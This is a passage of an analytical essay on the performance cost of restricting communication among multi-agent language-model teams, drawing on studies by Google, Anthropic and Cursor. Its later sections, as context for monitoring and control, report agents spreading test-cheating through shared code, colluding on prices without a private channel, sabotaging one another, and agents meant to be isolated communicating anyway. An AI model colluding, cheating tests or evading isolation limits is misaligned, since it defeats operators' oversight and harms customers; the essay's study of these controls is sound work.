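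None of these experiments compares a fixed ring with a fully connected team when the same facts are divided among the agents, so none measures the capability tax. Their results do give reason to expect that the tax varies greatly with the task and with where in the network the facts are held.

### Whether better agents would pay a larger tax

Mansuri and colleagues found that a team's accuracy on their hidden-profile task is roughly the product of two rates. One is *q*, how often the agents share enough evidence to determine the answer. The other is *u*, how often they then answer correctly. Suppose a limit on communication lets enough evidence through on at most a share *m* of the tasks. If *q* is no larger than *m*, the limit might cost nothing. If *q* is larger,

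capability tax = 1 − mu / (qu) = 1 − m/q

With a limit of *m* = 50%, the tax is zero for a team that shares enough evidence on only 30% of tasks, 17% for one that does so on 60%, and 44% for one that does so on 90%. The tax rises as agents get better at sharing evidence, but it doesn't change as they get better at reasoning about that evidence, because reasoning ability cancels out of the formula. This calculation is optimistic for weak teams because it assumes that the limit first blocks tasks they would have failed anyway.

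The gains from Consilience suggest that *q* can rise quickly without a new model. A company might test a ring on poorly organized agents, find almost no loss and adopt it. If the company later added a controller that got agents to share what they knew, the same ring could cause a substantial loss.

However, newer models do not automatically share more. On HiddenBench, neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models in August and September 2026. Models that reason before answering made better use of shared evidence than the older GPT-4o-mini, but they tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones, so they gained less from discussion. For now, limiting communication may reduce these stronger models' performance less than GPT-4o-mini's.

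Better agents might also need fewer links. An agent that understands what its teammates lack can send one relevant fact instead of its whole record, and it can relay other agents' facts more reliably. With such agents, a sparse network might only delay the answer in a task like finding a maximum. Their skill would help much less with sorting, because all the numbers still have to cross the few links.

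## Google's test of five ways to organize agents on practical work

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks including financial research, office work and programming. These are closer to what companies pay for than debating math problems or agreeing on a number. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, including hub-only and fully connected teams, so their results allow a direct estimate of the capability tax. The hub-only results matter most in practice because companies have built commercial products on that design.

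The December 2025 version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The 2026 version added two programming benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

### Six benchmarks and five arrangements

| Benchmark | What the agents have to do | Tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer questions about earnings, financial ratios and market trends that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes | 50 |
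| WorkBench | Carry out office requests involving email, calendars, projects and customer records | 100 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find an answer by combining information from several websites | 100 |
| Plancraft | Make a given item in the game Minecraft from the materials at hand | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in a real software project | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete a technical job by typing commands, such as configuring a network | 20 |

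The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts:

- The single agent works alone for up to 10 steps.
- The program joins the outputs of three isolated agents without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In the hub-only team, a coordinator divides the work among three workers for up to five rounds.
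- In the fully connected team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- The mixed team has a coordinator, but its workers can also send one another some messages.

### The tax on each kind of work

The table gives the average share of tasks completed. The last two columns compare the limited teams with the fully connected one. On Plancraft, for example, the tax on the hub-only team is 1 − 28.2/33.2, or 15%.

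| Benchmark | Single agent | Isolated | Hub-only | Fully connected | Tax on hub-only | Tax on isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | −4% | 10% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 6% | 16% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 8% | 40% |
| Plancraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 15% | 49% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | −2% | 10% |
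| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | 32.2% | 14% | −9% |

With each benchmark weighted equally, the hub-only team completed 44% of tasks and the fully connected team 46%, a capability tax of about 5%. The tax averages about 18% for isolated agents.

Most of the gaps between the hub-only and fully connected teams are small enough to be chance. Each Plancraft score covers 900 attempts, from nine models on 100 tasks. If two arrangements get different results on a quarter of those attempts, the margin of error for the gap is about ±3 points. The hub-only team scored 5 points lower on Plancraft and 4 points lower on WorkBench, just outside that margin, and 3 points lower on browsing, which is inside it. The true margins are probably wider, because all nine models attempted the same tasks. Isolation lowered scores by 14 points on browsing and 16 on Plancraft, and those losses are much too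 large to dismiss as chance.

The hub-only and fully connected teams differed by fewer than ten solved tasks on each programming benchmark. On SWE-bench, the hub-only teams solved 91 of 180 problems and the fully connected teams solved 89. On Terminal-Bench, the hub-only teams solved 50 and the fully connected teams solved 58, so the 14% tax there reflects a difference of eight tasks.

Comparing the mixed team with the hub-only team gives another estimate of the value of links between workers, since both teams have a coordinator. The mixed team scored 60.4% on financial analysis, 62.1% on WorkBench, 34.6% on Plancraft, 51.1% on SWE-bench and 29.4% on Terminal-Bench. The hub-only team scored 18% lower than the mixed team on Plancraft, 6% lower on Terminal-Bench, 1% lower on SWE-bench, no lower on WorkBench and 4% higher on financial analysis. The mixed team also took 60% more turns than the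 hub-only team, so its lead on Plancraft may partly reflect extra work.

Both comparisons suggest that removing direct communication between workers lowers performance only slightly on most of these tasks, as long as a coordinator remains. Plancraft looks like the exception, but no company would have reason to use a team of agents for it.

### Where one agent beats every team

A single agent completed 56.8% of Plancraft tasks, while the best team completed 34.6%. Replacing the single agent with a fully connected team would reduce performance by 42%, nearly three times the loss from limiting a team to hub-only communication. The single agent, which has no other agents to communicate with, is both the safest arrangement in terms of communication and the most capable on Plancraft.

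The single agent also came first on SWE-bench, though its lead over the mixed team was only two tasks out of 180. On Terminal-Bench, it completed one fewer task than the isolated agents. Teams had a large advantage only on financial analysis, where the hub-only team scored 81% higher than the single agent in relative terms. Fully connected teams led by 9% on browsing and 6% on WorkBench.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the work divides. To make a diorite wall in Plancraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A coordinator assigned the recipe research, the inventory check and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent. For a question about a company merger, by contrast, one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions while another read official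 filings and a third estimated the effect on operations. A single agent had to go through these sources one after another and covered each in less depth.

As in debate, messages also leave less room for reasoning when the budget is fixed. This matters more in Plancraft, where an agent has to track materials and the order of steps, than in research that agents can do in parallel.

Handoffs between agents may also lose information. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* gives this explanation for experiments by Tran and Kiela, who compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several steps of reasoning. With the same computing budget, the single agent was almost always best or tied for best. It keeps everything in one line of reasoning, while the agents in a team have to pass information to each other. The advantage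 depends on the single agent using its whole context well, which language models have trouble doing when the context is long.

A coordinator can also make up for some of these losses by checking what the workers send. Kim and colleagues measured how often several kinds of error occurred:

| Kind of error | Isolated | Hub-only | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
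| Drifting more than 5% from the right number | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Overlooking something already established | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Misunderstanding or clashing with another agent | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

The hub-only team did as well as the fully connected team or better in every row. It overlooked established facts least often, which is evidence against the idea that coordinators lose a lot of context. These errors don't explain why the hub-only team completed fewer tasks on four of the six benchmarks. The time it spent assigning work and collecting reports is a likelier cause, though the study does not separate the effect of that time from the effect of the errors.

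Additional tests on browsing combined strong and weak models in hub-only teams. In all three model families, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored higher than a strong coordinator with weak workers (21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's, and 23% against 18% for Google's). In Li and colleagues' star-shaped debate, by contrast, the stronger model helped more at the center. In the browsing tests, the workers did the searching, so their ability probably mattered more than it does when every agent attempts the same question.

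### Few links or few messages

Limiting which agents can message each other doesn't necessarily reduce how much they communicate. Hub-only teams averaged 27.7 turns per task with 0.39 messages per turn, and fully connected teams averaged 26.1 turns with 0.41 messages per turn. That makes about 11 messages per task for both.

The hub-only and fully connected teams also had the same number of links. A coordinator with three workers has three links, all running to the coordinator, and three fully connected agents have three links among themselves. The low tax on the hub-only team shows that a coordinator can replace direct contact among three workers with only a modest loss of capability. It is much weaker evidence about large teams, where a hub-only design has far fewer links than a fully connected one.

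The distinction matters for safety because banning messages between workers removes their private channels but doesn't reduce the number of messages to monitor. The operator can monitor everything at the coordinator, but the coordinator can still pass a bad idea from one worker to the rest. To reduce communication, the operator would also have to cap the number or length of messages.

Kim and colleagues did look for the point at which more messages stop helping. Among teams that communicate, they describe the success rate *S* as a function of *c*, the number of messages per turn:

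S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

Google's researchers report that performance levels off near 0.39 messages per turn. If that were right, operators could cap messages at that rate with almost no loss of performance. But in the formula, doubling the message rate *c* always adds 19 points, so predicted performance never levels off. The evidence for leveling off is that mixed teams took far more turns than hub-only teams without doing better. Mixed teams sent only 0.24 messages per turn, though, so their results can't show what happens above 0.39. The formula also predicts a 33% success rate for mixed teams, but they achieved 45%. There were only three kinds of communicating team, each assigned a single message rate, which is too little data to locate a plateau.

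Agents that learn to organize themselves may combine sparse and dense communication. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents trained on rewards for the whole group sent private messages mostly through a hub but read public messages widely. As the groups grew, public communication increased faster than the number of agents, while code output increased more slowly than the number of agents. An operator who restricted only private messages would barely constrain such a group.

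### What an error factor of 17 means

Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for isolated agents, 7.8 for fully connected teams, 5.1 for mixed teams and 4.4 for hub-only teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures seem to be strong evidence for using a coordinator and against isolating agents.

They don't mean that isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The factor estimates how much extra computation results from failures of coordination, based on the tokens in the agents' records. A simpler measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. On the four original benchmarks, isolated agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, which gives

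0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18

The ratio for the hub-only team is 1.01. No team's ratio could exceed 1.87, because a team that failed every task would have 1.87 times the single agent's failure rate. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The larger factor also had no clear relation to success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The factor is an indirect estimate, whereas researchers in the debate experiments could follow planted errors to the final answer. The success rates are a better guide to what an operator would lose.

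### How fair the comparisons are

The isolated agents had a serious handicap, because nobody compared their outputs or held a vote. In debate experiments, voting over isolated agents often did as well as full communication. A vote would be easy to add for web questions with short answers, and a program could test three competing software fixes and pick the best. The 40% and 49% taxes therefore reflect both isolation and an unusually poor way of combining the results. A company that isolated its agents would have an obvious reason to combine their results better.

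Budgets were less equal than the study's design suggests. A single agent could take 10 steps, while the workers in a hub-only team could take up to 45 between them and fully connected agents up to 27. Hub-only teams had nearly the same average success rate as single agents but only about a third of the success per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. This makes the single agent's wins more convincing. Hub-only and fully connected teams used similar numbers of tokens, so unequal budgets affect the estimates of the tax less.

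Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The study presents its overall averages for single agents and hub-only teams as covering all six benchmarks, but they match the averages for just the four original ones. On financial analysis, the hub-only scores for the three model families average 72%, yet the overall score is given as 63.1%. These inconsistencies are another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

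The researchers also built a statistical model to predict success from the task, the language model and the way a team communicates. In cross-validation, it explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations that weren't used to fit it. A much simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measurements such as message rates and error factors add almost nothing to the predictions.

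In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's article about the earlier version, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that the model identifies the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. In the later version, the 87% refers to held-out configurations on the same benchmarks. Predicting success on an unseen benchmark was much harder.

### Newer models on the browsing test

Kim and colleagues also ran three newer models on the 100 browsing tasks:

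| Model | Single agent | Isolated | Hub-only | Fully connected | Tax on hub-only | Tax on isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 0% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | −20% | 10% |

On average, the hub-only teams did about as well as the fully connected ones. Isolation lowered performance by 20%, half the drop seen with the older models, even though the program still joined the outputs without a vote. The large swings in the hub-only tax are expected with 100 tasks per model. The mixed team was not the best for any of the three models, although the statistical model had predicted it would be best for all of them.

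### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks, because little room for improvement remains while the coordination overhead stays the same. If so, the capability tax from limited communication would matter mainly for tasks that a single agent usually fails.

They checked the rule in 16 cases, combining eight models with the two programming benchmarks. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent. But picking the best of four teams after seeing the results makes a gain more likely, especially with only 20 tasks per case. The hub-only team alone lost in all seven cases at or above 45%, as the rule predicts. In the nine cases below 45%, it won five, tied two and lost two. The rule seems better at showing when to avoid a hub-only team than when to use one.

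Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out a statistical trap in comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score. If a single agent gets lucky, its score is too high and the team's apparent gain is too low by the same amount. Strong agents then seem to gain less from teams even if every agent really gains equally. Let *β* be the true change in the gain for each point of single-agent ability, and *λ* the share of the variation in scores that reflects real ability. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the measured slope tends toward

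λβ − (1 − λ)

In the 16 programming cases, *λ* is roughly 0.8, so the measured slope would be about −0.2 even if *β* were zero. This exaggerates the pattern but isn't enough to discredit the rule. Kim and colleagues now describe the 45% threshold as a practical aid to choosing a design, not a universal principle.

Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with another language model playing the customer. Their hub-only team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and one that advised on company policy. Each team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

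The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. The team should have helped in the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, it still lost by 10 points in one of these cases and tied in the other, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent for the tie.

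A design fault contributed to these losses. The coordinator could not see the definitions of the tools it told the database agent to use, and when told to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only 25% of the time. Yang and Shi tested a partial fix on a few tasks but did not repeat the whole experiment. They also ran a single agent through the same planning and review steps with the team's budget. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it scored 36%, compared with 12% for the team and 34% for the ordinary single agent. The extra planning therefore did no harm, and the loss came either from dividing the work or from hiding the tool definitions. The study has no fully connected team for comparison, so it cannot measure the capability tax of the hub-only design.

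Other tests from 2026 also favor a single agent on some kinds of work:

- Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. The fully connected teams in Google's study lost only 5% on SWE-bench, possibly because their agents debated the same problem instead of each writing part of the solution.
- *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a test of decisions for a simulated Mars rover. With GPT-5.5, a coordinated team used an average of 3,160 tokens and 36 seconds per decision, while a single agent used 548 tokens and 6 seconds. The team's overall score was no better.

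Very weak models may not benefit from teams either. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments with one to seven agents on command-line tasks. Larger teams raised accuracy only when the underlying model was good enough, and performance peaked at an intermediate team size. In Google's test, though, GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 SWE-bench problems alone and seven in a hub-only team.

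If the 45% rule holds even roughly, a better model can make the team unnecessary for a given task, and then there is no capability tax from limiting the team's communication. But companies also give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. A team is then most likely to help with financial research that divides into parallel parts. On that kind of work in Google's test, letting agents communicate only through a hub did not reduce performance.

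## How Anthropic and Cursor connect their agents

Anthropic chose the same hub-only design that did well on financial research in Google's test for a commercial research product. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, tried several designs on large programming projects and settled on one in which the agents that write code don't message one another. Both companies wanted speed and reliability, and neither presented its design as a safeguard, so their choices are evidence of how much communication developers think a team needs when performance is the goal.

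### Anthropic's lead agent and subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a feature of the chatbot Claude that researches questions on the web. It works as follows:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan, in case the work outgrows its context window.
2. It creates subagents, often three to five, and gives each a separate part of the question.
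3. Each subagent searches on its own and reports its findings to the lead agent.
4. The lead agent either creates more subagents or writes the answer.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so if the maximum score was 100%, the single agent can't have scored above 53%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the job and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

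A team is also more expensive to run than a single agent because it uses nearly four times as many tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic believes teams work mainly because they use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain may therefore come mostly from extra searching. Anthropic reported no test of a team whose subagents could message each other, so the capability tax of its design is unknown.

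In early versions of Anthropic's system, agents distracted one another with constant updates, which gave the company a reason to avoid unnecessary messages. The lead agent also sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents duplicated work. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated current supply chains. Messages between the subagents might have prevented this, but Anthropic instead taught the lead agent to give each subagent a clear objective and limits.

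However, Anthropic also listed the subagents' inability to coordinate as a bottleneck. The lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so it can't redirect them midway, and one slow search holds up the rest. The company expected that letting agents run at their own pace would eventually improve performance enough to justify the added complexity. The subagents wouldn't need direct links for this, because the lead agent could pass messages between them.

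### Twenty equal agents and one shared file

Cursor's experiments began as a personal project of Wilson Lin, who wanted to see whether AI could build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of the job and repeatedly declared success too early. Lin then divided the browser into parts that had to fit together and gave each to a separate agent. He recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this produced more code but not much better results, partly because the agents could neither communicate nor give feedback on the project as a whole.

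The next design gave all the agents equal status. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock prevented two agents from changing the file at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

This can happen if, for example, each agent needs the lock for a third of the time it takes to do a task. Three agents are then enough to keep the lock in constant use, and adding 17 more only lengthens the queue.

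This result is weak evidence against dense communication. The agents spent most of their time waiting for permission to edit a file, and reading a teammate's message doesn't require permission. Cursor also tried a version without locks, in which agents could read the file freely but an edit failed if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. The agents waited less, but they still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser. Lin blamed the lack of hierarchy. If that is right, the agents needed someone to assign responsibility more than they needed fewer communication links.

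### Planners and workers

Cursor therefore separated planning from coding, though it took several attempts to get the division right. In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, and a lead agent carried it out with the help of workers. The slowest worker delayed the rest, and the system could not adjust the plan when new problems came up. In another version, the lead agent also did the planning. With so many duties, it stopped launching new workers and sometimes did the coding itself.

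The final design is a tree with a planner at the top. The planner divides the project into tasks and can create subplanners, each responsible for one area. A worker takes a task, completes it in its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the work. The report covers what the worker did, along with any problems, doubts and discoveries. Workers never message one another and have no information about the larger system.

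A tree of 300 agents has 299 links, a density of 0.007. The agents also send little over these links, since a typical exchange is one task and one report. With this design, hundreds of agents worked on the browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At the peak, they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

Cursor originally had an agent called the integrator check and merge all the changes from hundreds of workers, which created a bottleneck. It later removed this hub and had workers merge their own changes into the common codebase and resolve any conflicts themselves. Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because many agents could try to fix the same small mistake and get in each other's way.

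It is hard to tell how much the reduced communication contributed to these results, because Cursor also changed the agents' roles, instructions and models. Lin switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models during the project because they followed instructions more precisely. Fortune (2026) also reported that Cursor credited newer models with staying coherent for much longer.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises doubts about how much hierarchy helps in general. It describes an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some swarms organized themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent that acted as chief executive and assigned the work. The arrangement made little difference, and all the games were bad. However, every agent could still post on a shared forum, so the experiment varied who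 was in charge but not who could communicate.

### Cursor's later swarm

In July 2026, Cursor published a test of an improved swarm. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the new swarm still consists of planners and workers. Its task was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual, without access to the original code, any tests or the internet. Cursor ran the old and new swarms with the same models and time limit, then scored them on a hidden set of database queries.

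| Measure | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, four combinations of models | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Conflicting changes, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Most conflicts in a single file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components in the code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code in the finished engine, Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

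The old swarm's conflicts are surprising because Lin had reported in January that hundreds of workers shared the browser's codebase with minimal conflicts. Keeping workers apart evidently works better for some projects and models than for others.

Part of the trouble was that planners in different parts of the tree didn't know about each other and would build the same feature in different ways. The old Grok 4.5 run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. In Cursor's accounts, this duplication is the clearest harm from missing links between agents. Test scores can fail to show it. With Fable 5 as the planner, the old and new swarms both eventually passed all the tests, which would imply a capability tax of zero, but the old swarm's program was more than six times as long.

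Cursor repaired this without giving the planners direct links. It instructed each planner never to leave the same decision to two different branches of the tree. It also added several ways to share information:

- Agents record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it.
- An agent that breaks shared code for a good reason leaves a comment explaining the change. Agents whose own code stops working then find the comment and adapt.
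- Agents maintain a folder of useful discoveries, the Field Guide, and every new agent receives its index at the start.

The new swarm also has a neutral agent that settles conflicting edits, a purpose-built system for tracking changes, and several kinds of review. Cursor introduced all of this together, so the test can't show which part mattered most. Still, two swarms with a similar tree of planners and workers performed very differently.

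The division into planners and workers also saves money. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the workers alone cost $9,373. When Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the coding, the workers cost $411 and the results were similar. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* attributes the difference in cost almost entirely to the models' prices. A company that can write such detailed instructions has a commercial reason to give workers narrow tasks and little context, whatever it thinks about safety.

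### Few messages, much shared state

Cursor's workers send very few messages, but they also share information through a common codebase. When one worker adds a changed function, other workers can read the new code and any comments in it. Lin compares this to the way ants and termites coordinate by altering their surroundings.

The Field Guide has an even wider reach. In the tree, a worker's discovery reaches another worker only through one or more planners, any of which can leave it out. A note in the guide's index goes directly to every agent that starts afterward. One agent's note can therefore reach hundreds of others even in a swarm with a message density of 0.007.

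Bad habits could spread the same way. In Vaid's small-team experiments, agents picked up cheating from a shared record of their teammates' code. Anthropic found similar behavior in a pricing game where three to eight agents each tried to maximize their own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. They still colluded without any direct channel, by matching each other's prices on a public list of offers.

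Agents can also negotiate through shared files. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. They sabotaged each other at first, but in many runs they later agreed on a truce, often by leaving apologies and explanations in files or commit messages.

Limiting messages alone would therefore improve safety less than one might expect from Cursor's sparse tree. An operator could also restrict the shared files, but that would probably reduce performance far more, because agents can't build one program together without seeing each other's code. Anthropic's research subagents need much less shared state because each can investigate its own part of a question and report its findings.

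Some coding jobs do divide this neatly. In another Anthropic project, agents worked in parallel without difficulty while each could take a different failing test. They got stuck when they turned to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In Anthropic's test of a shared job queue, agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded the queue with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted only 117 jobs.

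Operators could monitor the shared state instead of closing it off. The pace makes this difficult for people, since 1,000 commits per hour is one every 3.6 seconds, and Cursor's later system can handle about 1,000 per second at its peak. Automated reviewers could keep up more easily. Cursor already uses them to look for mistakes in the code, but detecting an aim that gradually spreads among agents is a different task.

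### Products with direct messages

Anthropic has since released tools with more direct links between agents. Morph's *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026) dates one of them, a feature of the programming tool Claude Code, to February 2026. A lead agent creates teammates that share a task list and can each message any other by name. The feature is experimental and off by default.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends teams for work in which agents need to share findings and challenge one another. One example is finding out why a program closes unexpectedly. A single agent tends to settle on the first plausible explanation, so Anthropic suggests having five teammates investigate different theories and try to disprove each other's. It argues that the theory that survives is much more likely to be correct.

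This argument is reasonable, but the documentation includes no measurements to support it. The debate experiments with short questions are another reason for caution, because agents often did no better after reading each other's answers. Communication may help more with debugging, where a teammate can run a new test and report evidence that the others lack.

Anthropic recommends small teams, usually three to five agents. It warns that teams use many more tokens than a single agent, and that agents that edit the same file may overwrite each other's work. For jobs with many dependencies, it recommends a single agent or ordinary subagents that report to a main agent.

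Even ordinary subagents in Claude Code can now message each other if the main agent named them when creating them. Anthropic gives each subagent that has the messaging tool a list of the other named agents it can contact.

Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes how separate sessions started by a user can message each other. This feature is on by default in recent versions. Claude can send a message without being asked, for example to warn another session that a change will break its work. The receiving agent sees the message but not the sender's conversation or files.

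Anthropic limits what messages between its agents can do. Claude Code tells the receiving agent that another agent wrote the message, and a message can't approve an action that requires the user's permission. In one mode, an automatic filter also reviews messages before they are delivered. These safeguards leave the links between agents in place, so they may reduce performance less than removing links would. However, they mainly target unauthorized actions, and agents could still develop a shared aim through messages that each look harmless.

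Anthropic still advises developers to start simple. Its *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents, and notes that many developers build teams where a single agent would do better. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* reserves shared state for work in which agents build on each other's findings. Anthropic has also scaled up the hub-based approach, introducing a feature in May 2026 in which Claude plans a job and runs hundreds of subagents in parallel.

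### What direct communication adds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes tests of agent teams on web research and programming. *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) outlines the two designs used in these tests. In the first, all the agents in a fixed team can message one another. In the second, a lead agent creates helpers and collects their reports. The sample program for the second design can deliver messages between helpers, but it doesn't tell them each other's names.

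The reported gains are modest. LLM Stats lists BrowseComp scores of 84.3% for a single agent and 88.5% for a team, a relative gain of 5%. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from scratch, a team of three reached a 60% pass rate about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. The team used more tokens in total. Both results compare a team with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of direct messages.

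Anthropic came closer to testing communication itself when it looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them review each other's findings and choose where to search. These agents, which used Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

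Most of this advantage may not come from the forum. The independent agents had instructions to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the swarm's discoveries were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. However, the swarm developed its own tools and specialties, and Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform independent work in the future.

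Newer models may also make better use of their connections to other agents. In the game-building test, the older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted into the common codebase.

The gap between models was wider when Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models scored between 17% and 36%. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. A sparse design could therefore reduce Mythos 5's performance substantially even if it barely affects the weaker models.

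## Whether firms would keep the limits under competitive pressure

Anthropic and Cursor adopted sparse designs because those designs worked well, so we can't infer from their choices what a company would do if limiting communication made its agents noticeably worse. The company's decision would depend largely on how much the tasks its agents could no longer complete were worth.

### The break-even value of a task

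Suppose a completed task is worth *V* to a firm and a failed one is worth nothing. Let *S* be the success rate, as before, and *K* the average cost of attempting a task. The average profit per task is then S × V − K. If the limited team costs less but also succeeds less often, it is the more profitable choice only when

V < (K(open) − K(limited)) / (S(open) − S(limited))

The limit therefore pays only while a task is worth less than the cost saved divided by the success rate lost.

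In a hypothetical example, an open team completes 80% of its tasks at $3 per attempt, and a limited team completes 76% at $2. The open team costs $1 more per attempt and completes 4 percentage points more of its tasks, so the two break even when a completed task is worth $1/0.04, or $25.

| Value of a completed task | Average profit, open team | Average profit, limited team |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.00 | $5.60 |
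| $25 | $17.00 | $17.00 |
| $500 | $397.00 | $378.00 |

The capability tax is 5% in every row, but the limit is worth its cost on the $10 task and not on the $500 task, where it saves $1 and loses $20. A customer who pays per attempt would pay up to $20 more for the open team on the $500 task, so a firm that kept the limit would have to charge much less than its rival.

If each failure also costs the firm *F*, for example in repairs, V + F replaces V in the formula. The open team is then the better choice for a $10 task if a failure costs more than $15.

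The break-even value also falls with the price of computing. If models became ten times cheaper to run, the limit in the example would save 10 cents per attempt, and it would save money overall only on tasks worth less than $2.50. Even at current prices, a hub-only limit would save a firm little to offset any lost successes, because the hub-only and fully connected teams in Google's test used similar numbers of tokens.

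Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated anyway. The cost of a limit therefore has to include the cost of enforcing it. If enforcement cost 60 cents per attempt in the example, the break-even value would fall from $25 to $10.

### Why useful limits might last

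The formula is irrelevant if a sparse team costs less and succeeds just as often. The limit then saves the company money whatever the task is worth, so the company will want to keep it without enforcement, even if its managers never think about safety. The ring in Li and colleagues' debates came close to this, using a third to a half fewer input tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Limits on communication can also prevent errors that would cost firms money. When cheating spreads among neighboring agents, a software company may sell code that passes its tests but doesn't work for customers, so the company has its own reason to slow the spread.

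Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has argued more broadly that safety and commercial success go together. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes him as saying at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned."

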